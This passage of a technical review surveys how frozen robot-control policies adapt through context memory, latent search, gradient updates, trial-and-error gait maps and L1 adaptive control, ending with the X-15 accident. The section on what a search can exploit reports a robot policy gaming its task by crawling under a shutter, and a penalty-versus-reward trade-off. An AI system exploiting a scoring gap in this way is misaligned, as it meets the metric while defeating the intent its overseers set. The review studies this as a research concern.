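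Li, Ai and colleagues, who built the readable estimator for the Unitree Go2 described earlier, compared their method in simulation with a policy that mapped history directly to actions, for which they cite LocoFormer as the model. That policy generally did worse than theirs once the robot's mass or joint range changed. They changed only those two properties, which are also the ones their estimator can represent. The comparison therefore supports using a readable estimate when developers know what is likely to change, but it doesn't test changes the estimator can't represent, such as a shortened leg.

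### Demonstrations on real robots

The hardware results are demonstrations, mostly on video. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Skild AI reports how many runs they made or how many failed, so the results show that each recovery is possible but not how often it happens. Skild AI states that the same model produced all the results, without fine-tuning for any particular case.

In the first case, the experimenters lock one knee of a walking Go2 by holding its motor at a fixed angle. The robot tips forward, shifts its weight back onto the other three legs and walks again after two to three seconds. Training included no three-legged robots, but it varied joint limits widely, and a locked knee is an extreme case of a narrow joint range.

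The researchers disable the wheels of a wheeled Go2 in software while the robot is rolling. Commands to the wheels stop having their usual effect, and the robot changes to a walking gait. When the wheels work again, it goes back to rolling. For a moment after each change to the wheels, the policy's record describes a body the robot no longer has. The demonstration shows that the policy can recover from an outdated record, at least when its next few commands produce clear evidence of the change.

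The experimenters also cut off a quadruped's lower legs, removing four joints and forcing it to walk on its knees. At first it steps in place. Liu and colleagues write that it begins to move forward after 7–8 seconds by taking large swings with its thighs, although one of their captions says this took tens of seconds. According to Skild AI, a controller trained only for that robot flipped over. In another demonstration, a robot on stilts takes a few unsteady steps before it walks normally.

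Only one hardware case depends on learning across attempts. The experimenters start a quadruped upright on its hind legs, which each touch the ground at a single point and have no ankle motor. Skild AI reports that the policy treats this body as a small humanoid, but it is harder to balance than an ordinary humanoid, which has broad feet and powered ankles. The robot falls before the policy can adapt. The experimenters keep the record of that attempt in memory and start again. On the third attempt, the robot walks on two legs and stays up when they push it or add weight.

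This recovery required people to pick the robot up and make sure its memory carried over to the next attempt. If the robot had kept recording while lying on the floor, its memory would no longer have included the first fall after half a minute. Whoever controls when the memory pauses and restarts therefore partly determines whether the robot learns from a fall.

Falling is also dangerous in itself. A small quadruped that falls twice on a laboratory floor does little harm, but a full-sized humanoid could injure someone the first time it falls. The training reward encourages the robot to follow speed commands and stay upright, and it penalizes high torque and abrupt joint movements. None of the reward terms Liu and colleagues list depends on who or what is nearby. In training, a fall only reduces the policy's reward, and later attempts can make up the loss. SCARED, covered in a later section,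 adds a limit on the harm a policy may do while it adapts from its context.

An operator could let the robot fall in a harness and load a record of the falls into the policy's memory before the robot starts work. The policy would benefit from this experience at first, but the record would drop out of its memory within about half a minute, like any other.

### Testing a policy that depends on its past

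If a reviewer starts every test with a blank memory, the tests cover only the policy's first few seconds of use. After that, the robot's action in a given posture also depends on what it did earlier. For example, after a robot's knee is repaired, its memory may still contain a record of limping.

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, recommends testing the same frozen policy with matched, mismatched and absent context. For LocoFormer, matched context would be a record from the robot's present body, and mismatched context would be a record from a different body or from before a repair. The simulation results cover the absent and matched cases. The wheel demonstration partly covers the mismatched case but doesn't measure how often the robot recovers.

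Wang and colleagues also ask developers to report the context length, the rules for resetting the context, and how results over repeated attempts vary with the amount of robot interaction used. For a walking robot, that amount should probably include falls as well as seconds, because a robot that walks after ten seconds of adaptation may have fallen three times in those ten seconds.

Even a policy that succeeds with a matched context may not be using it correctly. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) designed a test for this with robot arms in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one task, the arm takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show which tray the block came from. The test gives a frozen policy two histories, one for each tray, that end in exactly the same situation.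 It also fixes the policy's internal randomness, so any difference in the action must come from memory.

The test then checks separately several things that a success rate combines. These include whether the action changes when the memory changes and whether the action moves the block towards the correct tray. The strictest check is whether the choice is correct for both histories under every random seed.

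Zhang and colleagues applied it to Mem-0, a policy with an explicit memory bank that had completed the tray task in all 20 of its qualifying runs. Changing the memory changed the action in all 64 pairs of histories, but the policy passed the strictest test in only 20. In a task that involved swapping two blocks, every action also changed, but both memories led to the same choice of tray at the decision the researchers examined. On a physical two-armed robot, five of nine completed returns went to the wrong tray, about as many as expected by chance.

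*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* reports better results on similar tasks. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 robot-arm policies on human demonstrations, with records of up to 80 steps in simulation. When a policy with a long record managed to push or carry the block back, it usually chose the right place. With limited training data, the common failure was in the manipulation itself. In a pushing task that required memory, policies with a long record still did worse than those with a short one until the amount of data doubled. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a policy picks up accidental patterns in a small dataset.

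The two studies use different kinds of memory, and the stricter one examines single decisions before the robot can correct itself. Together, they suggest that a long memory can work with enough data, but that overall success is weak evidence about any one decision. LocoFormer has a great deal of simulated data, but nobody has published a test of it like the one Zhang and colleagues ran. In a simulator, testers could put a robot with a locked knee and a healthy robot in the same posture, swap their records, and check whether each action suits the body performing it.

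A record is easier to inspect than a latent like RMA's because it consists of sensor readings and commands, which a person can plot and replay. After an accident, someone with the frozen weights and a long enough log could recompute the policy's action, then change part of the record to see whether the action changes. Normally only the developer's staff could do this, since an operator with the log would also need the weights.

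### Memories that someone can inspect first

A deployed system's memory can hold more than its last few seconds of experience. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes JitRL, which keeps an external store of experience for language-model agents that use websites or play text games. The agents' weights stay frozen. Each entry in the store holds a situation, the action taken and a measure of how well things went afterwards.

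When the agent faces a new situation s, JitRL retrieves the most similar entries. It calculates V̂(s), the average outcome of all of them, and Q̂(s,a), the average for those in which the agent took action a. It then adjusts the model's score for that action:

z′(s,a) = z(s,a) + β[Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s)]

Here z is the original score, which the model uses to calculate the action's probability, and β sets the strength of the correction. In one example, an agent must find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The original scores are 0.90 for the "Catalog" link and 0.70 for "Marketing". Because the agent had found the reviews under "Marketing" in earlier attempts, the correction lowers the score for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raises the score for "Marketing" to 1.40.

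On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the success rate on the fifth attempt was 51.35%, compared with 36.30% for the same model without a memory. Adjusting the scores worked better than putting the retrieved experience into the model's prompt, with average success rates of 52.31% and 48.35% on the administration site.

JitRL's entries don't expire after half a minute, and a person can read them, delete one and see which of them changed a particular choice. But mistaken entries persist too. A second language model estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome, and Li, Lin and colleagues warn that wrong estimates can make the agent perform worse. JitRL also sometimes gives an untried action an optimistic score, which makes the agent explore while in use. On a website this may waste a click, but a robot exploring the same way could fall or break something.

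A third arrangement fixes the context before the robot moves. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) studies robot arms whose low-level controllers, which turn commands into torque, may differ. An arm with a soft controller can press a USB plug against the port and feel around for the opening. The same motion jams the plug if the controller is stiff, so the arm has to line it up first.

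Their policy receives three recordings of an arm working under the controller in use, possibly on a different task. A second network compresses these once, before the run, and the result stays fixed during it. The policy succeeded in about 50% of trials with types of controller absent from its training, compared with 17.5% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations without this context. With new stiffness settings, the rates were 52% and 28.5%.

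Those rates are too low for unattended work, and the policy can't use this context to respond if the controller changes partway through a run. But a reviewer can test the robot with the exact recordings it will use and approve the two together. Yang and colleagues also found that recordings can be used for more than one task. With recordings of the arm inserting a tool bit, the policy inserted a USB plug in 35% of trials, which was 78% of its success rate with USB recordings.

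## BFM-Zero: searching for a better latent for a humanoid robot

BFM-Zero controls the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. Its latent of 256 numbers selects a task, unlike RMA's, which encodes the robot's conditions. People can review a latent before the robot uses it, as they can a fixed set of recordings.

An operator gives BFM-Zero a reward, a pose or a motion, and a formula converts it into a latent. A search can then improve the latent if the robot performs badly, for example because it is carrying a load.

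### One policy for many behaviours

BFM-Zero is a behavioural foundation model, meaning a policy trained for a wide range of behaviours without a particular task. Li and colleagues trained the policy alongside two other networks, the forward map F and the backward map B. The backward map converts a state of the robot, such as standing with one arm raised, into 256 numbers. The forward map takes the current state s, an action a and a latent z, and summarizes where the robot will go if it takes that action and then follows the policy with that latent. Together they approximate

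M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

M is the amount of time the robot will spend in state s′, with later visits counting for less. FᵀB is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. ρ(s′) is how common the state is in the training data.

This forward-backward representation makes it possible to evaluate a reward r that played no part in training. The expected future reward, Q, is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there:

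Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a, z) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ [Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′)]

The sum in square brackets depends only on the reward. It is a list of 256 numbers, so it can serve as a latent. During training, the policy learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z)ᵀz large for every z. Setting z to the bracketed sum makes that quantity equal to the expected reward under r, so the policy then chooses actions that make the expected reward large.

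| Instruction | Latent |
|---|---|
| Reward r | z = (1/N) Σ r(sᵢ)B(sᵢ), over N sampled states |
| Goal pose g | z = B(g) |
| Motion s₁, s₂, … | zₜ = B(sₜ) + B(sₜ₊₁) + … + B(sₜ₊H), recomputed at each step |

If the reward is 1 whenever the right wrist is more than a metre high and 0 otherwise, the latent is proportional to the average of B over the sampled states where the wrist is that high. Rewards can also be added. On the real G1, Li and colleagues combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, and the robot did both.

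The method would find the best policy for any reward if the latent had unlimited length and the data covered every state. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) write that such models tend to collapse into a few useless behaviours when the latent is limited and the data is poor. For a simulated humanoid, they added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's states from those in recordings of people moving. The policy receives extra reward when the discriminator classifies its motion as a recording.

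BFM-Zero uses the same technique with 2.4 hours of recorded motion. Its training also penalizes actions that could damage or destabilize a real robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

### When a reward produces a poor latent

The latent computed for a reward depends on which states are sampled, so the same reward can produce different latents. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation several times in simulation, using 400,000 randomly chosen states. The results were fairly consistent for moving at 0.3 metres per second, but a few of the latents for standing still with the pelvis above 60 cm performed very poorly. The team suspects that domain randomization is partly responsible, because the sample mixes states from robots with different physics.

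Taking the states from the human recordings instead gave better results on average. The robot's own training data worked better for turning on the spot and crouching, which the recordings cover less well. An operator therefore has to choose a dataset that suits the task, as well as a reward.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause. Behavioral foundation models usually find the latent by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error between the requested reward and one that a latent can represent. BFM-Zero's formula amounts to the same fit. If ten of 1,000 states earn the full reward and the rest earn almost nothing, the average error can be low even when the fit is badly wrong for the ten that matter.

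They also prove a limit on the damage:

reward lost ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

Here Δr is the error in the fitted reward, and ‖Δr‖∞ is its largest magnitude in any state. ΔM is the difference between where the resulting policy spends its time and where the best policy would. Least squares reduces the reward error only on average and does not account for ΔM, so a small average error can still produce bad behaviour.

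Even latents that satisfy the same reward can produce different postures. Li and colleagues asked for the left wrist to be between 60 and 80 cm high and the right wrist above a metre. Five samples produced five postures that met the request, but the legs differed and the arms differed a lot. An operator who has tested one of these latents should store it, since entering the reward again may produce a different one.

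### The cross-entropy method

The policy may be able to perform a task well even when the formula gives a poor latent for it. Li and colleagues found this when they trained versions with latents of different lengths. The version with a 1,024-number latent did badly on some walking tasks at first, but after a search for a better latent, it matched or beat the versions with 32 and 256 numbers.

The developers searched with the cross-entropy method, which draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. The first batch centres on the formula's latent, with a spread that the developers choose. The simulator gives each candidate a score J(z), and the method keeps the best few per cent. Their average and spread define the distribution for the next batch.

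In the experiment on latent length, each search ran 20 rounds of 1,024 candidates, for a total of 20,480 simulated runs. Li and colleagues tried keeping between 1% and 10% of the candidates. The method needs only the scores, not their gradients, so it also works with a reward that jumps from 0 to 1.

The score adds up the task reward and subtracts penalties at every time step:

J(z) = Σₜ [r(sₜ) − α Σₖ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ)]

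Each cₖ is a penalty, and α sets the weight of the penalties. J weights every time step equally, whereas training discounts rewards by 2% per step, so a reward five seconds ahead keeps less than 1% of its value. A search using J can therefore favour a latent that keeps the robot balanced for longer, even though training gave little weight to rewards that far ahead.

A moving robot needs a sequence of latents. For a leap, Li and colleagues start with the latents from the motion formula, add random noise to the whole sequence, and simulate the results. They centre the next round on the sequences that worked best. Two schedules control the amount of noise, one across rounds and one along the sequence. The search uses 2,048 candidate sequences and six rounds.

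### Where the trials took place

For the load test, Li and colleagues searched for the latent in simulation. They added 4 kg to the simulated robot's torso and started from the latent for a one-legged pose. They also added a term to the score that rewarded keeping the right foot more than 15 cm off the ground without unintended contact. After 20 rounds, they attached a 4 kg mass to the torso of a real G1 and ran the new latent on it.

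With the original latent, the loaded robot lost its balance and hit something in its surroundings within 5 seconds. With the new one, it stood on one leg for more than 15 seconds. Li and colleagues state that the search took less than two minutes, but they don't give the number of trials.

The 4 kg load was well outside the training conditions. Training varied the mass of each body part by only 5%, so the torso would have to weigh at least 80 kg for an extra 4 kg to be within that range.

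For the leap, BFM-Zero changed the ground friction and searched for a sequence of latents that made the robot follow the intended motion more closely. The search reduced tracking error by about 29%, in a test the paper describes only in simulation.

In both cases, someone had to know what had changed and enter it into the simulator. If the real load weighs 6 kg, a search that assumes 4 kg optimizes the latent for the wrong load. If the load slips during the run, the latent does not change, and the robot can respond only through the policy's feedback and its short record of recent motion. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, 2026) instead groups latents by the physics they suit. When the physics changed, this method earned up to twice the reward of comparison methods.

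The simulator also differs from the real robot in ways that nobody modeled. Across six motions, the tracking error averaged 1.14 on the real G1 and 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. Li and colleagues consider the gap acceptable because it is small for each joint. But the error is still about 40% higher on the real robot, and a one-legged pose may leave little room for error.

Even so, the search produces a fixed list of 256 numbers as the new latent, which a reviewer could test in simulation with loads of 3, 4 and 5 kg, and with pushes, before anyone uses it on the robot. These tests would probably take longer than the search. Li and colleagues don't describe any such check.

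Even with a fixed latent, the robot's movements can vary. When the real G1 was pushed hard while using a latent for standing still with its arms out, it ran several steps before returning to the pose. The team had not trained it to do that, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*. Running probably prevented a fall, but someone who approved the latent after watching the robot stand still would not have seen that it also needs space to run.

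### Methods that update the latent with gradients

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) also freeze the policy's weights and change only the latent it receives. Both of their algorithms update the latent with gradients, which the cross-entropy method does not use.

The first, ReLA, trains a small new network to correct the model's estimate of future reward. It then works backwards through the policy to calculate how each number in the latent affects the corrected estimate, and adjusts the latent to raise it. The policy stays frozen, but the new network's weights change during adaptation.

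The second, LoLA, is closer to the cross-entropy method. It draws k latents from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and updates the mean:

μ ← μ + η · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ)(zᵢ − μ)/σ²

Rᵢ is the score of candidate i, R̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the others, and η is the step size. The update moves the mean towards candidates that score above the average of the others and away from those that score below it. This is a gradient update, but it estimates the gradient from scores and needs no backward pass through the policy.

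Sikchi and colleagues tested the algorithms on 64 simulated tasks. Within a few tens of attempts, performance was 10–40% better than with the formula's latents. On a humanoid, LoLA improved performance by about 40% in 20 attempts. Retraining the whole policy on the same humanoid quickly destroyed its skills, which is a practical reason to change only the latent.

ReLA sometimes made the robot perform worse before it improved. LoLA avoided this, but it has to restart the robot from arbitrary earlier states, including mid-stride, and only a simulator can reproduce those states exactly.

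In the simpler environments, ReLA and LoLA eventually reached similar scores with different latents. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a new latent is worse just because it is far from an approved one. The results also don't show that a nearby latent is safe.

Gradient updates can also adjust the latent without any trials. Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares latent and adjust it to widen the gap between the fitted rewards of good and bad states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. This improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the latent using stored data and penalizes distance from its starting point.

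Avoiding trials saves time and spares the robot, but it also means that the new behaviour has never run, even in a simulator, when the latent is ready. A search with simulated trials at least produces runs that someone can watch.

### Trial and error on a damaged robot

Some searches do take place on the physical robot. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in Nature in 2015) describes a six-legged robot that was taught to find a new way of walking after damage. The robot chose from a map of about 13,000 gaits prepared in advance and had no single network with a latent.

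To build the map, Cully and colleagues classified each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each leg had five possible values, which gave 15,625 types of gait. An algorithm repeatedly altered existing gaits, simulated the results and kept the fastest of each type. Building one map took 40 million simulated runs and about two weeks on one computer.

After damage, the robot first tries the gait with the best predicted speed and measures how fast it actually walks. A statistical model then updates the predictions:

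predicted speed of x = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(measured speeds − simulated speeds)

P(x) is the speed of gait x in simulation. The second term corrects this using the gaits already tried, and k and K give more weight to similar ones. If a gait that relies on a missing leg turns out to be slow, the predictions for similar gaits fall too. The robot next tries a gait whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest prediction left in the map.

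The median search after damage took eight trials and 66 seconds. At the slow end, it took about 16 trials and 134 seconds. These are the median speeds, in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

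Each condition in the table had at least 40 experiments, far more than most of the hardware tests described so far. The method also worked on an eight-joint arm across 14 combinations of faults, usually in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

The robot did not need to diagnose or simulate the damage, so it could recover from faults that nobody had anticipated. But it had to try gaits that nobody had tested on the damaged body, which would be far riskier for a humanoid carrying a load than for a low, six-legged machine.

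Reviewers could at least simulate all 13,000 gaits on an intact robot. BFM-Zero's latents vary continuously, so there is no complete list to test.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, 2026) describes a method for choosing latents when the reward can be learned only through interaction. The method similarly favors promising but uncertain options. On established benchmarks, it identified and optimized a new reward within a handful of attempts. The total reward lost while learning has a mathematical limit, but a single attempt could still be very harmful because the limit applies to the sum over all attempts.

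### What a search can exploit

Cully's robot scored each gait by its walking speed. A fast gait that overheated a motor would have counted as a success, because the score did not include temperature. Any search has this weakness, because it compares candidates only by their scores.

In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used the frozen BFM-Zero policy to control a simulated robot that had to lift a sliding shutter, pass underneath and stand up on the other side. With one search, which added corrections directly to the joint commands, the robot got through by crawling on its torso. They describe this as hacking the task. With a direct search over latents, the robot never lifted the shutter.

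Their own method combines the two. It draws a desired change in the joint commands, Δu, and calculates a change in the latent that should approximately produce it:

Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹Δu

J is the policy's Jacobian, a table of how each of the 29 joint commands changes with each of the 256 numbers in the latent. The λ term prevents very large changes to the latent. The frozen policy still produces every command. The robot lifted the shutter and crossed on its feet.

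The crawling solution came from adding corrections to the policy's output, which suggests that having the policy alone generate the commands rules out some shortcuts. Some latents could still produce unacceptable behaviour, because BFM-Zero's training data consists of human motion, and people also fall, crawl and fight. The real G1 performed fighting moves from this data, and a punch can be human-like enough to satisfy the discriminator and still injure someone.

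Most random latents also produced motions clearly different from anything in the training data. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 random latents and measured the distance between each resulting motion and its nearest match in the data. The most common distance was about 1.5, compared with 0.6 when the robot tracked a recorded motion.

The penalties cover joint limits, sudden changes in command, contact between the robot's own parts, foot angle and foot slipping. Like LocoFormer's reward, they don't depend on whether a person is nearby. They are subtracted from the task reward, so a search can accept larger penalties in exchange for a higher task reward. Suppose one latent has a task reward of 100 and penalties of 20, while another has a task reward of 130 and penalties of 40. The search chooses the second because its total is 90 rather than 80, even though its penalties are twice as high.

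Simulation scores can also fail to show that a penalty matters. When Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero without the penalties, its scores in simulation hardly changed and in some cases improved, but the real robot became severely unstable. An operator who judged a new objective by its simulated score could remove an important term without noticing a problem.

Swaminathan and colleagues describe each task as a series of physical effects, such as raising the shutter to a certain height, and use a language model to help convert the descriptions into scores. They then watch the simulated runs and rewrite any definition that allows an unintended result. Developers can repeat this until they are satisfied. An operator who enters a new reward on site may have only two minutes to review it while the search runs, and the approved network provides no check on the reward.

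The search also rejects any candidate that breaks a specified constraint, however well it scores. With a penalty instead, a high enough task score could outweigh the violation. The rejection happens in the simulator, so a person or object missing from the simulated scene can't trigger it.

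## Adding a correction to a policy's output with adaptive control

A residual correction changes the command after the policy has produced it. If the policy commands 5 newtons from a motor and another component adds 2, the motor receives a command for 7. Such a correction is easy to log and cap, but how predictable it is depends on whether a learned network or a fixed rule computes it.

### Learned corrections and computed ones

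Most of what researchers call residual learning trains a second network by gradient updates. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a common form:

a = μ(s) + ω · r(s)

Here μ is a base policy that stays fixed, r is the learned correction, and ω is a constant between 0 and 1 that scales r. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) trains such a correction in simulation around a frozen robot-arm policy. The new network's output starts at zero, so training begins from the base policy's behavior. Once trained, the correction is as hard to predict as any other network's output.

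Adaptive control instead computes the correction with a fixed rule, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) falls between the two types because a fixed learning rule updates the correction's weights while the robot runs. The policy itself stays frozen, and the paper claims no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

### How L1 adaptive control computes the correction

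Cheng and colleagues start from an equation for how the robot's state x, its positions and speeds, changes under a command u:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ

The functions f and g describe the nominal robot, and the controller requires both. The disturbance σ covers everything the nominal model leaves out, such as a load, a weak motor or wind.

A state predictor runs alongside the robot and computes where the state should be, x̂, using the current disturbance estimate σ̂:

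dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ̂ − a(x̂ − x)

The last term pulls the prediction back towards the measured state, and the constant a sets how hard. Every T seconds, the controller turns the prediction error into a new estimate:

σ̂ = −[a / (e^(aT) − 1)] · (x̂ − x)

If the robot moves more slowly than predicted, x̂ − x is positive and σ̂ is negative, meaning that something is holding the robot back. The controller takes the part of σ̂ that the motors can cancel, σ̂ₘ, and smooths it with a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. It then subtracts the result from the policy's command:

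u = π(x) − filtered σ̂ₘ

The filter keeps rapid jumps in the estimate out of the motors. A constant K sets how quickly its output follows its input.

Suppose a policy commands a steady 5 N to accelerate a 1 kg cart, and 2 N of drag that the nominal model doesn't include acts on the cart. This example uses a = 10, T = 0.005 seconds and K = 200, as in one of Cheng and colleagues' simulations. During the first 5 milliseconds the estimate is still zero, and the cart falls 0.00975 metres per second behind the prediction. The factor in the brackets is 195, so the new estimate is −195 × 0.00975, or about −1.9 N. The filter passes 63% of this after another 5 milliseconds and 95% after 15. The command rises from 5 N to about 6.9 N, which leaves a net force of about 4.9 N.

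The policy hasn't changed, but it now controls a cart that responds almost like the nominal one. In this example the correction takes about 20 milliseconds, while RMA's latent takes around half a second to settle. L1 control is faster because it corrects for the drag without identifying its cause.

### Disturbances the motors can't cancel

The drag on the cart is a matched disturbance, meaning that it acts in the same way as the motor, so the motor can oppose it directly. If the cart also carries a hinged pole, with no motor at the hinge, and something pushes the pole, no force on the cart can cancel the push's effect on both the cart and the pole. The part that remains is an unmatched disturbance.

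A cart with a pole has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) but only one motor command. The controller estimates the disturbance in all four variables and separates the part the motor can counteract from the rest. The control law does not correct for the rest, so the policy has to handle it through ordinary feedback.

A small correction therefore doesn't mean that conditions are normal. The controller has already computed the discarded estimate, so an operator could use it as a warning and stop the robot when it grows large. Cheng and colleagues don't test this.

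### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In simulation, Cheng and colleagues trained a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, each weighing 0.5 kg. With the correction, the policy still succeeded consistently when the cart weighed 3 kg or when the pole was a third of its normal length. The corrected policy failed in two of ten random combinations of cart mass, pole mass and pole length. Both failures involved large changes to the pole's mass, which cause unmatched disturbances.

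A simulated quadrotor showed the same division. The correction kept its path close to the ideal one when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, and when the mass and inertia were two to five times normal. The correction helped less in a horizontal wind, because the propellers push along the quadrotor's vertical axis and the quadrotor must tilt before it can oppose a sideways force. This test is weaker evidence about learned policies, because the quadrotor's policy came from trajectory optimization and was not a trained network.

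The hardware tests used a Pendubot, an arm with two links and a motor only at the first joint. The task was to swing both links upright and balance them. The researchers reduced the effect of the motor commands by 40 or 50%, attached up to 450 g to the second link (167% of the link's mass), and pulled on the arm with a rubber band. They tested three policies, one each from PILCO (which learns a model of the dynamics), SAC (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and SAC with domain randomization.

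| Policy | Tests passed alone | Tests passed with L1 correction |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SAC | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| SAC with domain randomization | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Cheng and colleagues report each test as a single pass or failure, so the table doesn't show how reliably the arm would repeat the result. Domain randomization alone did nearly as well as the correction. But in simulation, the policy trained with it got much worse when motor commands had only 30% of their normal effect, while the corrected policies lost little. The randomized policy had been trained only on effects down to 50%, and when the team tried a wider range, the resulting policies were worse.

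The correction also caused a problem in the nominal test, with nothing added to the arm. The researchers had to lower K for the randomized policy to avoid large vibrations in the upright position because, they explain, this policy already reacts strongly to errors. A correction that works well with other policies can therefore work badly with an approved policy, even under the conditions for which that policy was approved.

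### What the error bound assumes

Cheng and colleagues prove that after the first T seconds the error in the disturbance estimate stays below

2√n(η₁ + η₂)T + √n(1 − e^(−aT))(θ + ρ)

where n is the number of values in the state, η₁ + η₂ limits how fast the disturbance can change, and θ + ρ is the largest size it can have. Sampling more often makes T smaller, and both terms shrink towards zero.

The proof requires a known nominal model and a state measured without noise. The disturbance must be bounded and must not change too abruptly. Motors may be weaker than expected, but they must not push opposite to the command. The state and the commands must also stay within fixed limits. A robot that is falling over may not meet that condition, so the proof bounds the estimation error but does not show that the robot stays upright. An earlier version of the work, *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning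 Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), cites stability guarantees from other work that need stronger assumptions, such as that all disturbances are matched and that the motors' strength is known.

Sensor noise in the measured state passes directly into the estimate. For most of the Pendubot tests, Cheng and colleagues set a to 150 and T to 0.005. These settings reduce the noise in the estimate by lowering the factor that multiplies the prediction error from 195 to 134. But because the arm's state is four-dimensional, the second term of the bound alone is then 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 times the largest possible disturbance. Always estimating zero would satisfy a tighter bound, so confidence in the method on the real arm has to come from the experiments.

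### The X-15 accident

Adaptive controllers also depend on actuators behaving as modeled. The X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, shows what can happen when actuators don't. One of the three aircraft carried Honeywell's MH-96, a control system that adjusted its own gain. The gain sets how far the tail surfaces move to correct an unwanted rotation. It needs to be high in the thin air at high altitude, where the surfaces have little effect, and low in dense air.

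NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It needed neither measurements of the air nor an accurate model of the aircraft. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere.

The rule relied on the system detecting the oscillation. Play in the mechanical linkage could absorb small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain rose too far. A large command from the pilot could also hide the oscillation by saturating the electronics. At high gain, the system could command the control surfaces to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. Pitch and roll used the same surfaces, so a large command in one could leave no capacity to control the other. According to NASA, the aircraft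 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's 65th flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, and Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

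The adaptive system was one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues also blame untested experimental equipment, confusing instruments, and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss to a combination of failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments. NASA's 1971 report attributes the breakup to violent motions that the saturated system could no longer damp, while Barshi and colleagues attribute it to loads from the oscillating control surfaces.

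Adams could have switched the MH-96 off, and was supposed to when he changed to manual control. Barshi and colleagues conclude that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. But he had an extremely high workload and little reliable information. An off switch is of limited use if a person has to diagnose the fault and reach the switch within 17 seconds.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. Adams recovered from the spin in the real flight, but the simulated aircraft did not.

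Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof accounts for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move, and it recovered from the same fault. They say that with this controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. The simulation doesn't support such a strong claim, because a loss of effectiveness is exactly the type of fault the controller's equations include, and the simulation left out the misleading instruments and the pilot's response to them.

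The X-15 crash is not direct evidence about L1 control, because the MH-96 changed a gain, whereas L1 control adds a correction. But the crash does bear on the assumptions in the equations that Cheng and colleagues use, which leave out play in the joints and limits on how fast a motor can respond. Both are common in robots, and both made the X-15's controller adjust in the wrong direction. Engineers haven't abandoned adaptive control, though, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system planned for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

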